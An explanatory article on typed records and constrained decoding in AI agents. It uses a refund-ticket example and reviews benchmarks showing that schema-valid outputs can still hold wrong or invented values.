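# Typed intermediate representations as a check on unsupported agent decisions

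## What is a typed intermediate representation, and which errors could it stop?

A typed intermediate representation (or "typed record") is a structured object, with named fields of fixed types, that a language model fills in before a person or program acts on the model's reading of a text. Developers use typed records in AI agents partly because ordinary software can easily handle a date or a yes/no value but can do little with a paragraph of English. They also hope that a model that has to set down the facts of a case field by field will be less likely to act on facts that nobody supplied. How much this helps depends on the kind of error and on what the agent does with the record afterwards.

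An agent here is a language model running in a loop with access to tools. A tool is a function that another program can run, such as a database lookup or a payment, and a tool call is the model's request to run it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the model emits a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, the application's code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then either calls another tool or finishes. A tool call is therefore already a small typed record. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires every tool to have a name and a formal description of its parameters, and requires the servers that offer tools to validate the inputs they receive.

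The idea is much older than today's agents. Early dialogue systems used slot filling. A flight-booking program, for example, had slots for origin, destination and date, and asked questions until it had filled them. Semantic parsing went further and translated a whole sentence into a formal expression, such as a database query, that a machine could execute. Both took a lot of work for each new subject area. Language models removed much of that work, because a developer can now describe the wanted structure in the prompt. Microsoft's TypeChat, a library from 2023, does this with TypeScript type definitions. According to Microsoft's *Introduction* to the library, TypeChat builds a prompt from the types, validates the model's response against them, uses the model to repair a response that fails, and then summarises the result, without using a model, to confirm that it matches what the user meant.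 Only the last step addresses whether the contents are right. The project's FAQ, quoted in Visual Studio Magazine (2023), gives its purpose as "increasing safety in natural language interfaces". TypeAgent, Microsoft's sample code for a personal agent, uses TypeChat schemas to define the agent's actions. According to Microsoft's *TypeAgent* page, the same principle, "distilling models into logical structures", also applies to the agent's memory and plans.

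### A refund agent

Suppose a shop that sells kitchen equipment refunds any customer who asks within 30 days of delivery. On 6 April its support agent receives this ticket:

> Order 48213. I ordered the blender on 2 March and the jug was cracked when it came. Lovely packaging, shame about the contents. Someone on your phone line told me I had until the end of April to send it back. I'd like a refund please.

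The agent has to fill in a record with four fields and then grant or refuse the refund.

| Field | Type | Allowed values | Correct entry for this ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| order_number | string | five digits | 48213 |
| delivery_date | date or null | any date, or null | null |
| sentiment | enum | positive, negative, mixed | mixed |
| refund_requested | boolean | true, false | true |

The correct delivery date is null because the customer gives the date of the order and never mentions the date of delivery.

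The schema, which specifies the record, consists of the first three columns and a rule that all four fields are required. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of the schema language that the Model Context Protocol uses, defines a schema as a kind of grammar, meaning a list of rules that determines which structured documents belong to a set. An output that parses and meets every rule is schema-valid. A required field must appear by name in the record, but its value can be null if the type permits null.

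An enum, or closed-vocabulary field, takes its value from a fixed list, as sentiment does here. An escape value is a permitted value that lets the model report missing information. Null does this for the delivery date, and a designer might add an entry such as "insufficient_evidence" to an enum. A model abstains when it declines to give a value because the evidence is missing.

Developers have to add escape values to a schema themselves. In OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a feature for output that follows a schema, every field must be required, and a developer who wants an optional one has to allow null explicitly. The sentiment field in the table has no escape value. If a customer wrote only "Order 48213, refund please", the model would still have to label the message positive, negative or mixed.

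The record in the last column is valid, and it is correct because every entry agrees with the ticket. But it is not sufficient to decide the case, because it has no delivery date and no field for what somebody promised on the phone.

### Three ways to use the record

Two agents can fill in this same record and differ completely in how much the record matters to the refund.

In a *format-only* design, the record only sets the format of the answer. The model reads the ticket and writes one object containing the four fields and a fifth called "decision". Nothing in this design makes the decision depend on the other fields, though a reader who sees a date next to a refusal will take the date as the reason. OpenAI notes that the model produces fields in the order in which the schema lists them, so if "decision" comes first, the model decides on the refund before it records any facts. Putting "decision"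 last is better, but the model still has the whole ticket in its context and can base its decision on that. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), a paper on whether models' explanations are faithful to how they reach their answers, makes the general point that a system needs structural restrictions to make a prediction depend causally on generated reasoning, and that producing the reasoning before the prediction is only the minimum.

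A *record-only* design takes the ticket away. Once the model has filled in the record, a fixed program decides, and the record is all that the program receives. For the shop, the program might run:

- if refund_requested is false, do nothing;
- if delivery_date is null, look the date up in the order system;
- if delivery was at most 30 days ago, grant the refund;
- otherwise refuse it.

If $x$ is the ticket, $r$ the record and $d$ the decision, then $r = f(x)$ and $d = g(r)$, so the ticket can affect the decision only through the record. Two tickets that produce the same record on the same day must get the same decision, whatever else they contain.

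*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a system of this kind for clinical guidelines. A model reads a patient's notes and fills in the conditions that the guideline uses, each with a value from a permitted set. If a condition has to be computed, the model extracts only the raw evidence and a rule program does the computation. (For refunds, the model would copy out a date and code would count the days.) The rule program then follows the guideline's decision graph without calling a model, so identical inputs always take the same path. Where the guideline leaves several options open, however, a model picks among the permitted ones.

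The decision depends on the record because the step that makes it receives no other input. Fixed rules are convenient for that step but not required. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and colleagues (2020) proposed a text classifier with two parts, an extractor that selects snippets of the text and a separate classifier trained only on those snippets. They argue that the snippets are a faithful explanation of the prediction, however complex the classifier is, because it receives nothing else. By the same reasoning, a second language model that received only the four fields would have to work from them, though it might add assumptions about blenders and customers from its training. Fixed rules exclude those assumptions unless the programmer writes them in.

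Somebody has to be able to write the rules. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, recommends this arrangement when the input is unstructured but the way to decide on it is known, and advises against it when the way to decide is unknown. A 30-day limit is easy to write as a rule, but an instruction like "Use your judgement with loyal customers" is not.

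A record-only design bases the decision on the record but doesn't check how the model filled in that record from the ticket. A model that reads the ticket in favour of a refund could enter a delivery date that produces one, and the rules would apply that date like any other.

The usual agent loop leads to a different arrangement, *record-plus-text*, in which the deciding model receives both the record and the original text. In the loop that Anthropic describes, each new request to the model contains the original messages as well as the earlier tool calls and their results. So if an agent saves the ticket's fields with one tool call and chooses the refund with the next, it can still see the ticket when it chooses. This helps because the model can read the phone promise, which is missing from the record. But the model can also ignore the null delivery date, count 35 days from 2 March, and refuse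 the refund. In the notation above, $d = g(r, x)$, and nothing prevents $g$ from ignoring $r$. A format-only design that puts the decision last works in much the same way, but within a single response.

### Five errors, and what a type can do about each

**Malformed output** causes the program that reads it to fail. For example, the model might write "disappointed but polite" in the sentiment field or put an apology before the record. Types are meant to exclude this error, and in principle they exclude all of it. A validator can reject the bad record afterwards, or constrained decoding can prevent it by giving zero probability to every token that would break the schema. The guarantee covers only the rules that the system enforces. OpenAI's older JSON mode, for instance, ensures that the output parses as JSON (a common text format for structured data) but not that it matches any particular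 schema.

The model **invents a value**, entering 10 March as the delivery date. The ticket neither states nor implies that date, so it is an unsupported value, and asserting such a value as if it were known is fabrication. Counting from 10 March gives 27 days, so the customer gets a refund based on the invented date. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives another example, in which a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place and the model calls a weather tool for New York.

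A schema cannot exclude this because the validator never receives the ticket and so cannot check 10 March against it. Dusseault and colleagues require validation rules to accept or reject a document based only on the schema and the document itself. Their draft allows that a separate scheme could consult outside data, but puts such schemes beyond its scope. Even checks that seem to concern meaning test only form. For example, a field can have the format "email", but Dusseault and colleagues limit the check to syntax and do not expect a validator to find out whether the address exists.

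A schema limits the values a model can invent. A five-digit pattern rules out "the blender order" as an order number, but not an invented number such as 48231. An escape value lets the model abstain but doesn't ensure that it will. If an enum has no escape value, the model may have no valid alternative to guessing, in which case the schema contributes to the error.

In a **misassigned text** error, the model enters 2 March, a real date from the ticket, in the wrong field, so the shop counts 35 days and refuses. A type check catches this only when the text has the wrong type for the field. It would reject 48213 as a date, but it would accept an order date in place of a delivery date because both are dates. Giving the two dates separate types would not help much, because the model would still choose which type to give 2 March.

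Catching either kind of wrong date requires a source check, which tests whether a value can be traced to a passage of the input and so needs the ticket as well as the record. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes an agent with a similar check. For each operation the model extracts from a user's request, it must give the start and end positions of the supporting passage, and ordinary code checks, among other things, that those positions fall inside the message. If the model's output fails twice, the turn stops before anything runs. With a check like this, the model would have no passage to cite for the 10 March date in the refund record. The check would probably let 2 March through, since that date appears in the ticket's first line.

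A valid record can still omit a fact. Suppose the customer wrote that the blender came on 12 March, but the model entered null for the date. The record is valid because the field is present and allows null. Banning null would prevent this mistake, but it would also force the model to invent a date whenever the real one is missing.

The phone promise is different because the schema has no field for it. OpenAI requires developers to forbid any field that the schema does not list, so the model cannot add one. Suppose the order system gives the delivery date as 4 March, which is 33 days ago. The record-only program refuses the refund, even though the customer relied on a promise from the shop's staff. Stricter typing of the existing four fields would not have changed this. The designer could add a field for staff promises, but would have to think of it before the ticket arrives. A catch-all field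 for "other relevant facts" would hold the promise, but a fixed rule could use it only to pass the ticket to a person.

**A correct record can still lead to a wrong decision.** Suppose the programmer had written the shop's rule as "refuse unless delivery was within the last 30 days". The model correctly enters null for the delivery date, and the program refuses because a missing date does not meet that condition. A schema can restrict the decision to a list such as grant, refuse or ask the customer, but it cannot ensure that the choice is right. Types in the deciding program help a little. Some programming languages won't compile code that does arithmetic on a possibly missing date until the programmer handles the missing case, although the programmer may still handle it badly. In a record-only design, the fault is at least confined to one rule, affects every ticket with a missing date alike,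 and stays fixed once somebody corrects it. When a model makes the decision, the same fault can appear on one ticket and not on the next.

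## How does constrained decoding guarantee a valid record, and why does validation still fail?

A language model writes a record one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a piece of punctuation. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1, one of Meta's open models), and the software that runs the model picks one. Before each pick, constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero.

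### From schema to mask

A program called a grammar engine first compiles the schema into a form it can follow token by token. A flat record like the refund agent's needs only a finite-state machine, which is a set of positions with rules for what may come next at each one. Outlines, an open-source engine, turns the schema into a text pattern and then into such a machine, as Chavan (2026) describes in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. Records that can nest to any depth also need a stack to track which braces are still open. XGrammar, another open-source engine, uses a machine with a stack, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

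*DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an engine has to track its position in the current rule, the stack, and earlier choices such as which fields the model has already written. In its example, a single token consists of two closing braces. The first closes an inner object and the second closes the outer one, so the engine can permit the token only if the outer object already has all its required fields.

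Fields are much harder to track if they can come in any order. With $k$ required fields, there are $2^k$ possible sets of fields already written, and Cao and colleagues prove that a finite-state machine needs at least that many states, which for 20 fields is over a million. Fixing the order avoids this, which is probably one reason hosted services do it. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, whatever order the schema lists them in. This can matter to an agent, because if "decision" is required and the fields for the facts are optional, the model writes the decision before the facts, even when the designer put it last.

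Once the engine has compiled the schema, it repeats the same few operations for every token. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, state them formally. Let $h_t$ be the prompt together with everything the model has written before step $t$, and let $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ be the model's own probability for token $a$. The engine works out the permitted set $A(h_t)$, which contains each token that still leaves some way to finish a valid record. It sets the probability of every other token to zero (this is the mask) and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to one again:

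$$q(a \mid h_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(a \mid h_t)}{\alpha(h_t)} & \text{if } a \in A(h_t) \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } \alpha(h_t) = \sum_{b \in A(h_t)} \pi(b \mid h_t)$$

Reddy and colleagues use the term "feasible mass" for $\alpha$, the share of probability the model had already assigned to permitted tokens. The software picks a token from $q$, the engine updates its position, and the cycle repeats until the software picks the stop token.

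The guarantee follows from the definition of $A$. Unless the schema contradicts itself, at least one valid record is possible at the start, and each permitted token keeps at least one possible. The engine permits the stop token only when the text is a complete valid record, so any output that ends with the stop token is valid. The guarantee requires the engine to compute $A$ correctly for every rule in the schema and the model to reach the stop token. Most of the failures below happen because one of these two conditions isn't met.

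The speed of constrained decoding is mostly a solved problem, at least for modest schemas. XGrammar separates tokens that depend on context from those that don't and computes masks in advance, according to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026). In Chavan's tests, XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds on the slowest schema. Anthropic stores compiled grammars for 24 hours after their last use, so only the first request with a new schema has to wait for compilation.

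### One enum field, with numbers

Suppose the refund agent has read the blender ticket and written its record as far as the opening quotation mark of the sentiment field. The probabilities here are made up, and for simplicity each word is one token.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| disappointed | 0.40 | 0 |
| mixed | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| negative | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| positive | 0.02 | 0.04 |
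| all others | 0.08 | 0 |

The total probability of the allowed outputs is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.52, so the constraint raises the probability of "mixed" from 0.30 to 0.30 / 0.52, or about 0.58. This changes the most likely output from "disappointed", which the refund program cannot read, to "mixed", which is correct.

A customer who writes "Order 48213, refund please" expresses no feeling, so the true answer is something like "neutral", which is not on the list.

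| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | 0.90 | 0 |
| negative | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| mixed | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| positive | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| all others | 0.01 | 0 |

The model gave "negative" a 5% probability, but masking makes it the most likely allowed value. If the software always picks the most likely token, it labels every ticket like this one "negative". The refund program then receives the same word as it would for a furious customer, with nothing in the record to distinguish the two cases.

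The feasible mass fell from 0.52 to 0.09 between the two tickets, so it is tempting to use a low value as an alarm. It would be a noisy one. Reddy and colleagues point out that feasible mass is also low when the model would simply have begun with a sentence such as "The answer is 14" and the grammar demands a brace. Even within the sentiment field, a model might spread its probability over "upset" and "annoyed" when "negative" would do perfectly well. (Masking also changes the odds between whole valid records, which matters for how well models reason in a required format.)

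### Asking for the format, and retrying

The simplest alternative is to put the schema in the prompt and ask the model to follow it, which often works but guarantees nothing. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, reports that an older model, gpt-4-0613, scored below 40% on the company's own tests of complex schemas, while a newer model with Structured Outputs scored 100%. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand complicated schemas, so the constraint doesn't account for the whole difference.

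Chavan's comparison is cleaner because it tests the same models with and without constraints. Five small open models each attempted 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or writing a function call. Without constraints, the share of valid outputs ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models. With Outlines or XGrammar, every output was valid. With only 14 tasks per model, 78.6% is 11 valid outputs, so these results are better evidence that constrained decoding works on manageable schemas than that any particular failure rate is typical.

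A second alternative is to validate and retry. The program parses the output and checks it against the schema. If a check fails, the program asks the model again, usually with the error message attached, until a record passes or the attempts run out. Microsoft's TypeChat repairs bad responses this way. If each attempt failed independently with probability $f$, all $n$ attempts would fail with probability $f^n$, so a 10% failure rate would drop to one in a thousand after three attempts.

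Failures are not independent, though. Chavan repeated the tasks at three temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token), with three samples at each, and found that the failures were stable. A model that writes a price as text rather than as a number will tend to do so again. The error message is meant to stop the model from repeating its mistake, but it can also cause new ones. Barali and Paudel (2026) found in *Padding to k* that sending the message back makes models pad lists with entries that don't belong.

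| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format described in the prompt | Nothing | Any kind of malformed output |
| Validate and retry | Every record that passes meets every rule that the validator checks | No record passes before the attempts run out |
| Constrained decoding | Every finished output meets every rule that the engine enforces | The output is unfinished, or the engine does not enforce some rule |

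Some guarantees are weaker than they sound because the grammar enforces less than the schema requires, as in OpenAI's JSON mode. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared a general JSON grammar with grammars built from each request's schema, on 99 requests. For every model, the general grammar did better than no grammar, and the schema-specific grammars did better still.

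These methods work well together. When a developer turns on constrained output, Anthropic automatically adds a description of the expected format to the prompt. The developer still has reason to run a validator afterwards.

### Outputs that never become a record

**Truncation** is the simplest failure. Every request has a token limit, and a model that reaches it stops, even in the middle of a field. The mask can't prevent this because it always permits another token in a free-text field. In an extreme case described by OpenAI, a developer turns on JSON mode but doesn't ask for JSON in the prompt, and the model may write whitespace until it hits the limit. JSON allows whitespace between its parts, so the mask permits each of those tokens.

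A refusal also may not follow the schema. When Claude, Anthropic's model, declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. Anthropic's service still returns the status code for a successful request, so a program that checks only that code will try to read the refusal as a record. The program should also check the field that gives the reason the model stopped. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field, and warns that its content filter can cut a record off partway through.

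*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), a benchmark of data extraction from emails, counts **empty output** as an outright failure, alongside text that doesn't parse and fatal schema violations. A working grammar would not permit the stop token before the record has begun, so an empty answer suggests that something went wrong outside the grammar. The model may, for example, have used up its tokens before starting the record. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the final answer and lets the model reason freely beforehand. Where the token limit also covers that reasoning, long reasoning could leave no room for the record.

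Even a finished record can differ slightly from its schema. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, so a model can return "Conversation Topic 3" when the list contains "Conversation topic 3", and the service reports no error. A strict validator would reject the record, and Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing values.

### Rules that the engine does not enforce

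JSON Schema has many more keywords than any hosted service accepts. Anthropic does not support minimum and maximum values for numbers, limits on text length, or schemas that refer to themselves, and it supports a minimum list length of only 0 or 1. OpenAI accepts limits on numbers and list lengths, but not for fine-tuned models. AWS's *Structured output* says that Amazon Bedrock validates the schema at the start of a request. Barali and Paudel report that Bedrock cannot enforce a list minimum above 1 either. That gap rarely matters, because only 0.3% of the real schemas they counted set a minimum of 2 or more on a list of strings or objects.

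Anthropic and OpenAI both return an error for an unsupported schema keyword. A developer who uses Anthropic's software libraries may not see that error, because the libraries can rewrite the schema before sending it. The Python library then validates the response. So a quantity of −3 could pass decoding and then fail validation, even though every component works as designed.

Schema size is a separate obstacle. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 enum values in a schema. Anthropic's limits are tighter, and one of them affects escape values. A request can have at most 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as a date that may also be null. If a record has 20 nullable fields, the developer has to split the request, replace some nulls with a text value such as "not_stated", or stop allowing the model to leave those fields unanswered. Anthropic also suggests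 making optional fields required where a reasonable default exists, which is sensible for a page size but not for a delivery date.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) provides the main measurements of what engines can enforce. Its 9,558 real schemas come from sources such as GitHub, function-calling data and the configuration files of Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. Geng and colleagues tested six frameworks, leaving out the smallest and largest GitHub schemas. For the open-source engines, a small Llama model wrote one record per schema, with up to 40 seconds to compile the schema and another 40 to write the record. For three of the collections, the table shows the percentage of schemas that each engine accepted, followed by the percentage for which the resulting record was valid.

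| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 / 90 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |

On short function-call schemas, constraints added only a few points to what the model managed alone. On the GitHub schemas they helped much more, but the best engine still produced a valid record for fewer than half of the largest ones. Outlines did worse there than no constraint at all, mainly because it ran out of time. OpenAI's service refused most of the GitHub schemas and was nearly always right about those it accepted. Google's Gemini service behaved similarly on function calls, accepting 86% and getting all of those right, but it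 supported fewer than 1% of the schemas in either GitHub column. (The two companies used their own models, so their rows aren't directly comparable with the rest.)

These numbers are for engine versions from late 2024. OpenAI has since added several keywords that Geng and colleagues marked as unsupported, including text patterns and limits on numbers, and I expect all the rows would look better today. Their findings on how engines fail are more lasting. Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with examples of valid and invalid records. Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 of the 43 categories and let an invalid record through in only one. XGrammar failed to compile in 3 categories but let invalid records through in 38. A developer sees a compile error immediately but may not notice that the engine ignores a rule until the model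 breaks it, and then only a validator will catch the violation.

An engine can also forbid records that the schema allows. Cao and colleagues found that this had a large effect on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. On a function-calling benchmark, one such model scored 37.3% when the grammar fixed the order of the fields and 81.6% when it allowed any order.

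More recent tests still find gaps. In *STAGE* (2026), XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 test schemas. Even on those 798, it raised a small model's share of valid outputs only from 92.1% to 95.2%.

Rules that span several fields are especially hard to enforce. A designer can write "if refund_requested is false, delivery_date must be null" in JSON Schema with the keyword "if", but none of the six frameworks supported that keyword in late 2024. They also all lacked support for "oneOf", which requires a record to match exactly one of several alternatives and appeared in 1,437 of the schemas. Standard JSON Schema cannot express some other rules. For example, it has no keyword to require that a delivery date be on or after the order date, so ordinary code has to compare the two once the record exists.

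### Failure rates in real use

Benchmark designers and users choose schemas differently. ScrapeGraphAI is an open-source library that uses language models to extract records from web pages. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) analysed about 9 million requests that the library logged in mid-2025 and found that 93% of the responses were valid. Two schemas for Chinese shopping sites made up more than half of the log, so the researchers kept at most five examples of each schema. This left 93,695 records, of which 96.5% were valid. The data don't show which responses came from constrained decoding, so neither figure measures the effect of constraints.

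Brach and colleagues attribute the invalid responses to model errors such as truncation and refusals, to the library fetching an error page or a CAPTCHA instead of the content, and to pages that consisted mostly of images. In the last two cases the invalid response was useful because it showed that there was nothing to extract. Constrained decoding would have turned many of those responses into valid records. OpenAI warns that the model always tries to follow the schema, so it can invent values when the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case.

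Validity fell from 98% to 20% for schemas nested seven or more levels deep, and to about 65% for those with 200 or more keys. I would not treat these as general thresholds, because few schemas in the data were that deep and 87% of the requests went to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When Brach and colleagues tried GPT-5.6 on 408 examples with deep schemas, 98% of its records were valid. But those examples were easier than the original data, because the researchers had kept only cases in which GPT-5-nano had already produced a valid record.

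The same experiment illustrates how a high validity rate can hide failures of the constraint itself. Brach and colleagues sent 2,761 requests each to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the providers' structured-output modes. Whenever a provider rejected a request, their script tried again in plain JSON mode. The final records were valid 98.8% of the time for GPT-5.6 and 98.3% for Claude. But Claude's structured-output mode had handled only 1,056 of the requests. It turned away 1,459 because the script exceeded a limit on how many grammars the service would compile per minute, which has nothing to do with the schemas. It rejected another 245 because of the schema:

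| Reason for rejection | Requests |
|---|---|
| Schema too large or too slow to compile | 132 |
| Unsupported rule about additional fields | 89 |
| Other unsupported keywords | 14 |
| Defective schema | 10 |

Excluding requests that hit the rate limit, the service rejected 4.5% of the simplest schemas and 91% of the most complex. When it accepted a schema, 99.9% of the records were valid, but the guarantee often didn't cover the complex schemas, where it would have been most useful. GPT-5.6 needed the fallback only three times, but the experiment ran with the "strict" setting off, and OpenAI promises to reject unsupported schemas only when that setting is on.

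### Permitted values and true values

Brach and colleagues also checked whether valid records were correct. Three of them compared 100 of GPT-5-nano's records with the source web pages. All 100 had passed schema validation, because the researchers had discarded any that failed, but the checkers still changed 272 of the 858 values, or 32%. Some changes only replaced a paraphrase with the page's own wording, so fewer than 32% of the values were false.

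In one of Chavan's tests, the task was to search the web and email the results. A small model under XGrammar made both function calls with every required field present and got full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

The masking rule cannot catch such things because, for a given schema, the permitted set depends only on what the model has written in the record so far, not on the ticket. When the refund agent reaches the delivery date, the engine permits null, 10 March, 12 March and every other date, whether or not the customer mentioned one. The model's own probabilities determine which it writes. A developer cannot use Anthropic's citations feature to tie each value to a passage of the source, because the service returns an error if a request combines citations with JSON output. Constrained decoding can therefore guarantee that delivery_date contains a date or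 null, but not that the value is correct.

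## How often are the values in a valid record correct?

If the refund agent enters the order date as the delivery date but gets the other three fields right, its record is still schema-valid. Its value accuracy, the share of fields that match the reference answer, is 75%, but the record as a whole is wrong.

Researchers report validity, value accuracy and the share of fully correct records, and these measures can differ widely. If a model gets each field right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 10-field record right only $0.95^{10}$ of the time, or about 60%. A developer would most like to know how often every field that affects the decision is correct. None of the studies below report this, but it can't be lower than the share of fully correct records. In the refund program, for example, an error in the delivery date can change the decision, but an error in the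 sentiment field can't, because the program only records that field.

### Twenty-one models on three kinds of text

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of value accuracy so far. In each task, a model receives a source text, a question and a schema, and must return a record that answers the question. The 5,000 text tasks come from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Another 209 tasks use text that optical character recognition (OCR) software extracted from PDFs, and 115 use transcripts of meetings lasting 15 to 85 minutes. The models receive only text, so the scores don't include errors they would make when reading scans or transcribing speech.

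To score a record, the researchers break it down into paths, each of which leads to one value. In a list of directors, for example, the first director's name has the path "directors.0.name". If $G$ is the set of paths in the reference answer, $g(p)$ is the reference value at path $p$ and $m(p)$ is the model's value there, then

$$\text{value accuracy} = \frac{|\{p \in G : m(p) = g(p)\}|}{|G|}$$

If a record breaks its schema, all of its values score zero. On the text tasks, a record also scores zero if its paths differ too much from those of the reference answer. Complex schemas count for more in the averages.

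The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, alongside the highest value accuracy of any model. All figures are percentages.

| Source | GPT-5.4: valid | GPT-5.4: value accuracy | GPT-5.4: fully correct | Best value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 99.9 | 82.5 | 48.6 | 83.0 (GLM-4.7) |
| OCR text | 92.0 | 54.6 | 10.1 | 67.2 (Gemma-4-31B) |
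| Meeting transcripts | 86.9 | 18.0 | under 1 | 23.7 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Combined | 99.3 | 79.8 | 46.9 | 80.4 (GLM-4.7) |

The combined row is close to the first row because the Wikipedia tasks make up about 93% of the weight. (Its figure for fully correct records excludes the meetings.) The second row is therefore more relevant than the headline figure to a developer who wants to process scanned invoices.

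These scores come from models that had the schema only in their prompt. Singh and colleagues also ran three models on the meeting tasks with the provider enforcing the schema, and value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Even the gains seem to come from validity. Because invalid records score zero, dividing value accuracy by the share of valid records gives the accuracy among valid records alone:

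| Model | Valid, without → with enforcement | Value accuracy, all records | Value accuracy, valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 95.6 | 23.7 → 27.0 | 27.6 → 28.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3 → 86.9 | 19.0 → 21.2 | 24.6 → 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 → 80.8 | 18.0 → 17.3 | 20.7 → 21.4 |

No model's score in the last column changes by more than a point. Enforcement changed how many records were valid but had almost no effect on how accurate the valid ones were, though 115 tasks is a small sample. GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid records with enforcement than without it, perhaps because some of its answers reached the 2,048-token limit.

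### How many of these errors are real?

Exact matching is a harsh test. If the reference answer gives a director's nationality as "American" and the model writes "United States", the model gets no credit. It also gets none for "First of December" in place of "December 1st", or for a correct list in a different order. In one of the paper's examples, the schema requires a free-text field called "reasoning", so a record would count as fully correct only if its explanation matched the reference word for word.

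Other mismatches are plainly errors. In one meeting, the speakers described a product for people aged "15 to 35 years" and a model entered "25 to 35". Singh and colleagues give examples of both kinds but don't say how common each is.

The paper also reports a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words. It raises GPT-5.4's combined result from 79.8% to 86.9%, and the best result on meetings from 23.7% to 46.4%. Treating this score as the true accuracy would be a mistake, because its formula gives "25 to 35" a score of 0.57 for sharing two words with the right answer but still gives "United States" nothing.

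The meeting score, 23.7%, is the hardest to interpret. One task asks for the key technical decisions and action items, and the reference answer includes "Write baseline for prototype". Few note-takers at that meeting would have chosen those exact words, so the score doesn't mean that three-quarters of the values were false. Long transcripts probably also make extraction harder, as Singh and colleagues argue.

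The zero for invalid records also affects the rankings. GPT-OSS-20B came last on Wikipedia text with 69.3%, but only 85.8% of its records were valid. Among those, its value accuracy was about 81%, close to GPT-5.4's 83%. On OCR text, Gemma-4-31B led mainly because nearly all of its records were valid. Among valid records alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, with 71% against 68%. (The records that a model manages to complete may be the easier ones, so this comparison isn't entirely fair either.)

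The researchers switched reasoning off wherever they could, arguing that extraction is closer to looking something up than to solving a problem and that companies usually run it without reasoning. But they built the text tasks from questions that require combining several passages, where reasoning could plausibly help. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the same models can do with reasoning on.

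Two possible conflicts of interest matter less. The researchers work for JigsawStack, which makes Interfaze-Beta, an extraction model in the ranking. It came sixth overall, so the scoring doesn't obviously favour it. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the reference answers for the text tasks, which people then edited. It may have gained a little from exact matching because its phrasing survived, but it came fourth on those tasks.

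On Wikipedia text, GPT-5.4 scores 99.9% for validity but 82.5% for value accuracy. Fairer scoring would narrow this gap but not close it, because some of the mismatches are invented or altered facts, which are errors under any reasonable scoring.

### Images, emails and long PDFs

The gap also appears when models work from images. Apple's *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) pairs about 1,800 screenshots, photographs, documents and charts with schemas. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced valid records 97.7% of the time and matched 71.5% of the fields, but only 11.4% of its records were fully correct. Accepting near misses raised that last figure to 18.9%. The scoring is strict about nested objects, each of which counts as a field of its own and fails if anything inside it is wrong. But it doesn't penalize a model for adding fields that the reference answer doesn't have,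 which is a serious omission for anyone worried about invented values.

Feng and colleagues gave credit for correct fields even in invalid records, and their results show that validity is a poor guide to accuracy. Qwen3-VL (32B) produced valid records 48% of the time and matched 58.4% of the fields, while Qwen2.5-VL (72B) produced valid records 87% of the time and matched 57.9%.

They also compared prompting with the providers' structured-output modes on about 1,200 tasks whose schemas both OpenAI and Google accept. All six models matched fewer fields in structured-output mode, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of matched fields fell from 76.2% to 71.8%. This result is worse for enforcement than the one from the meeting tasks.

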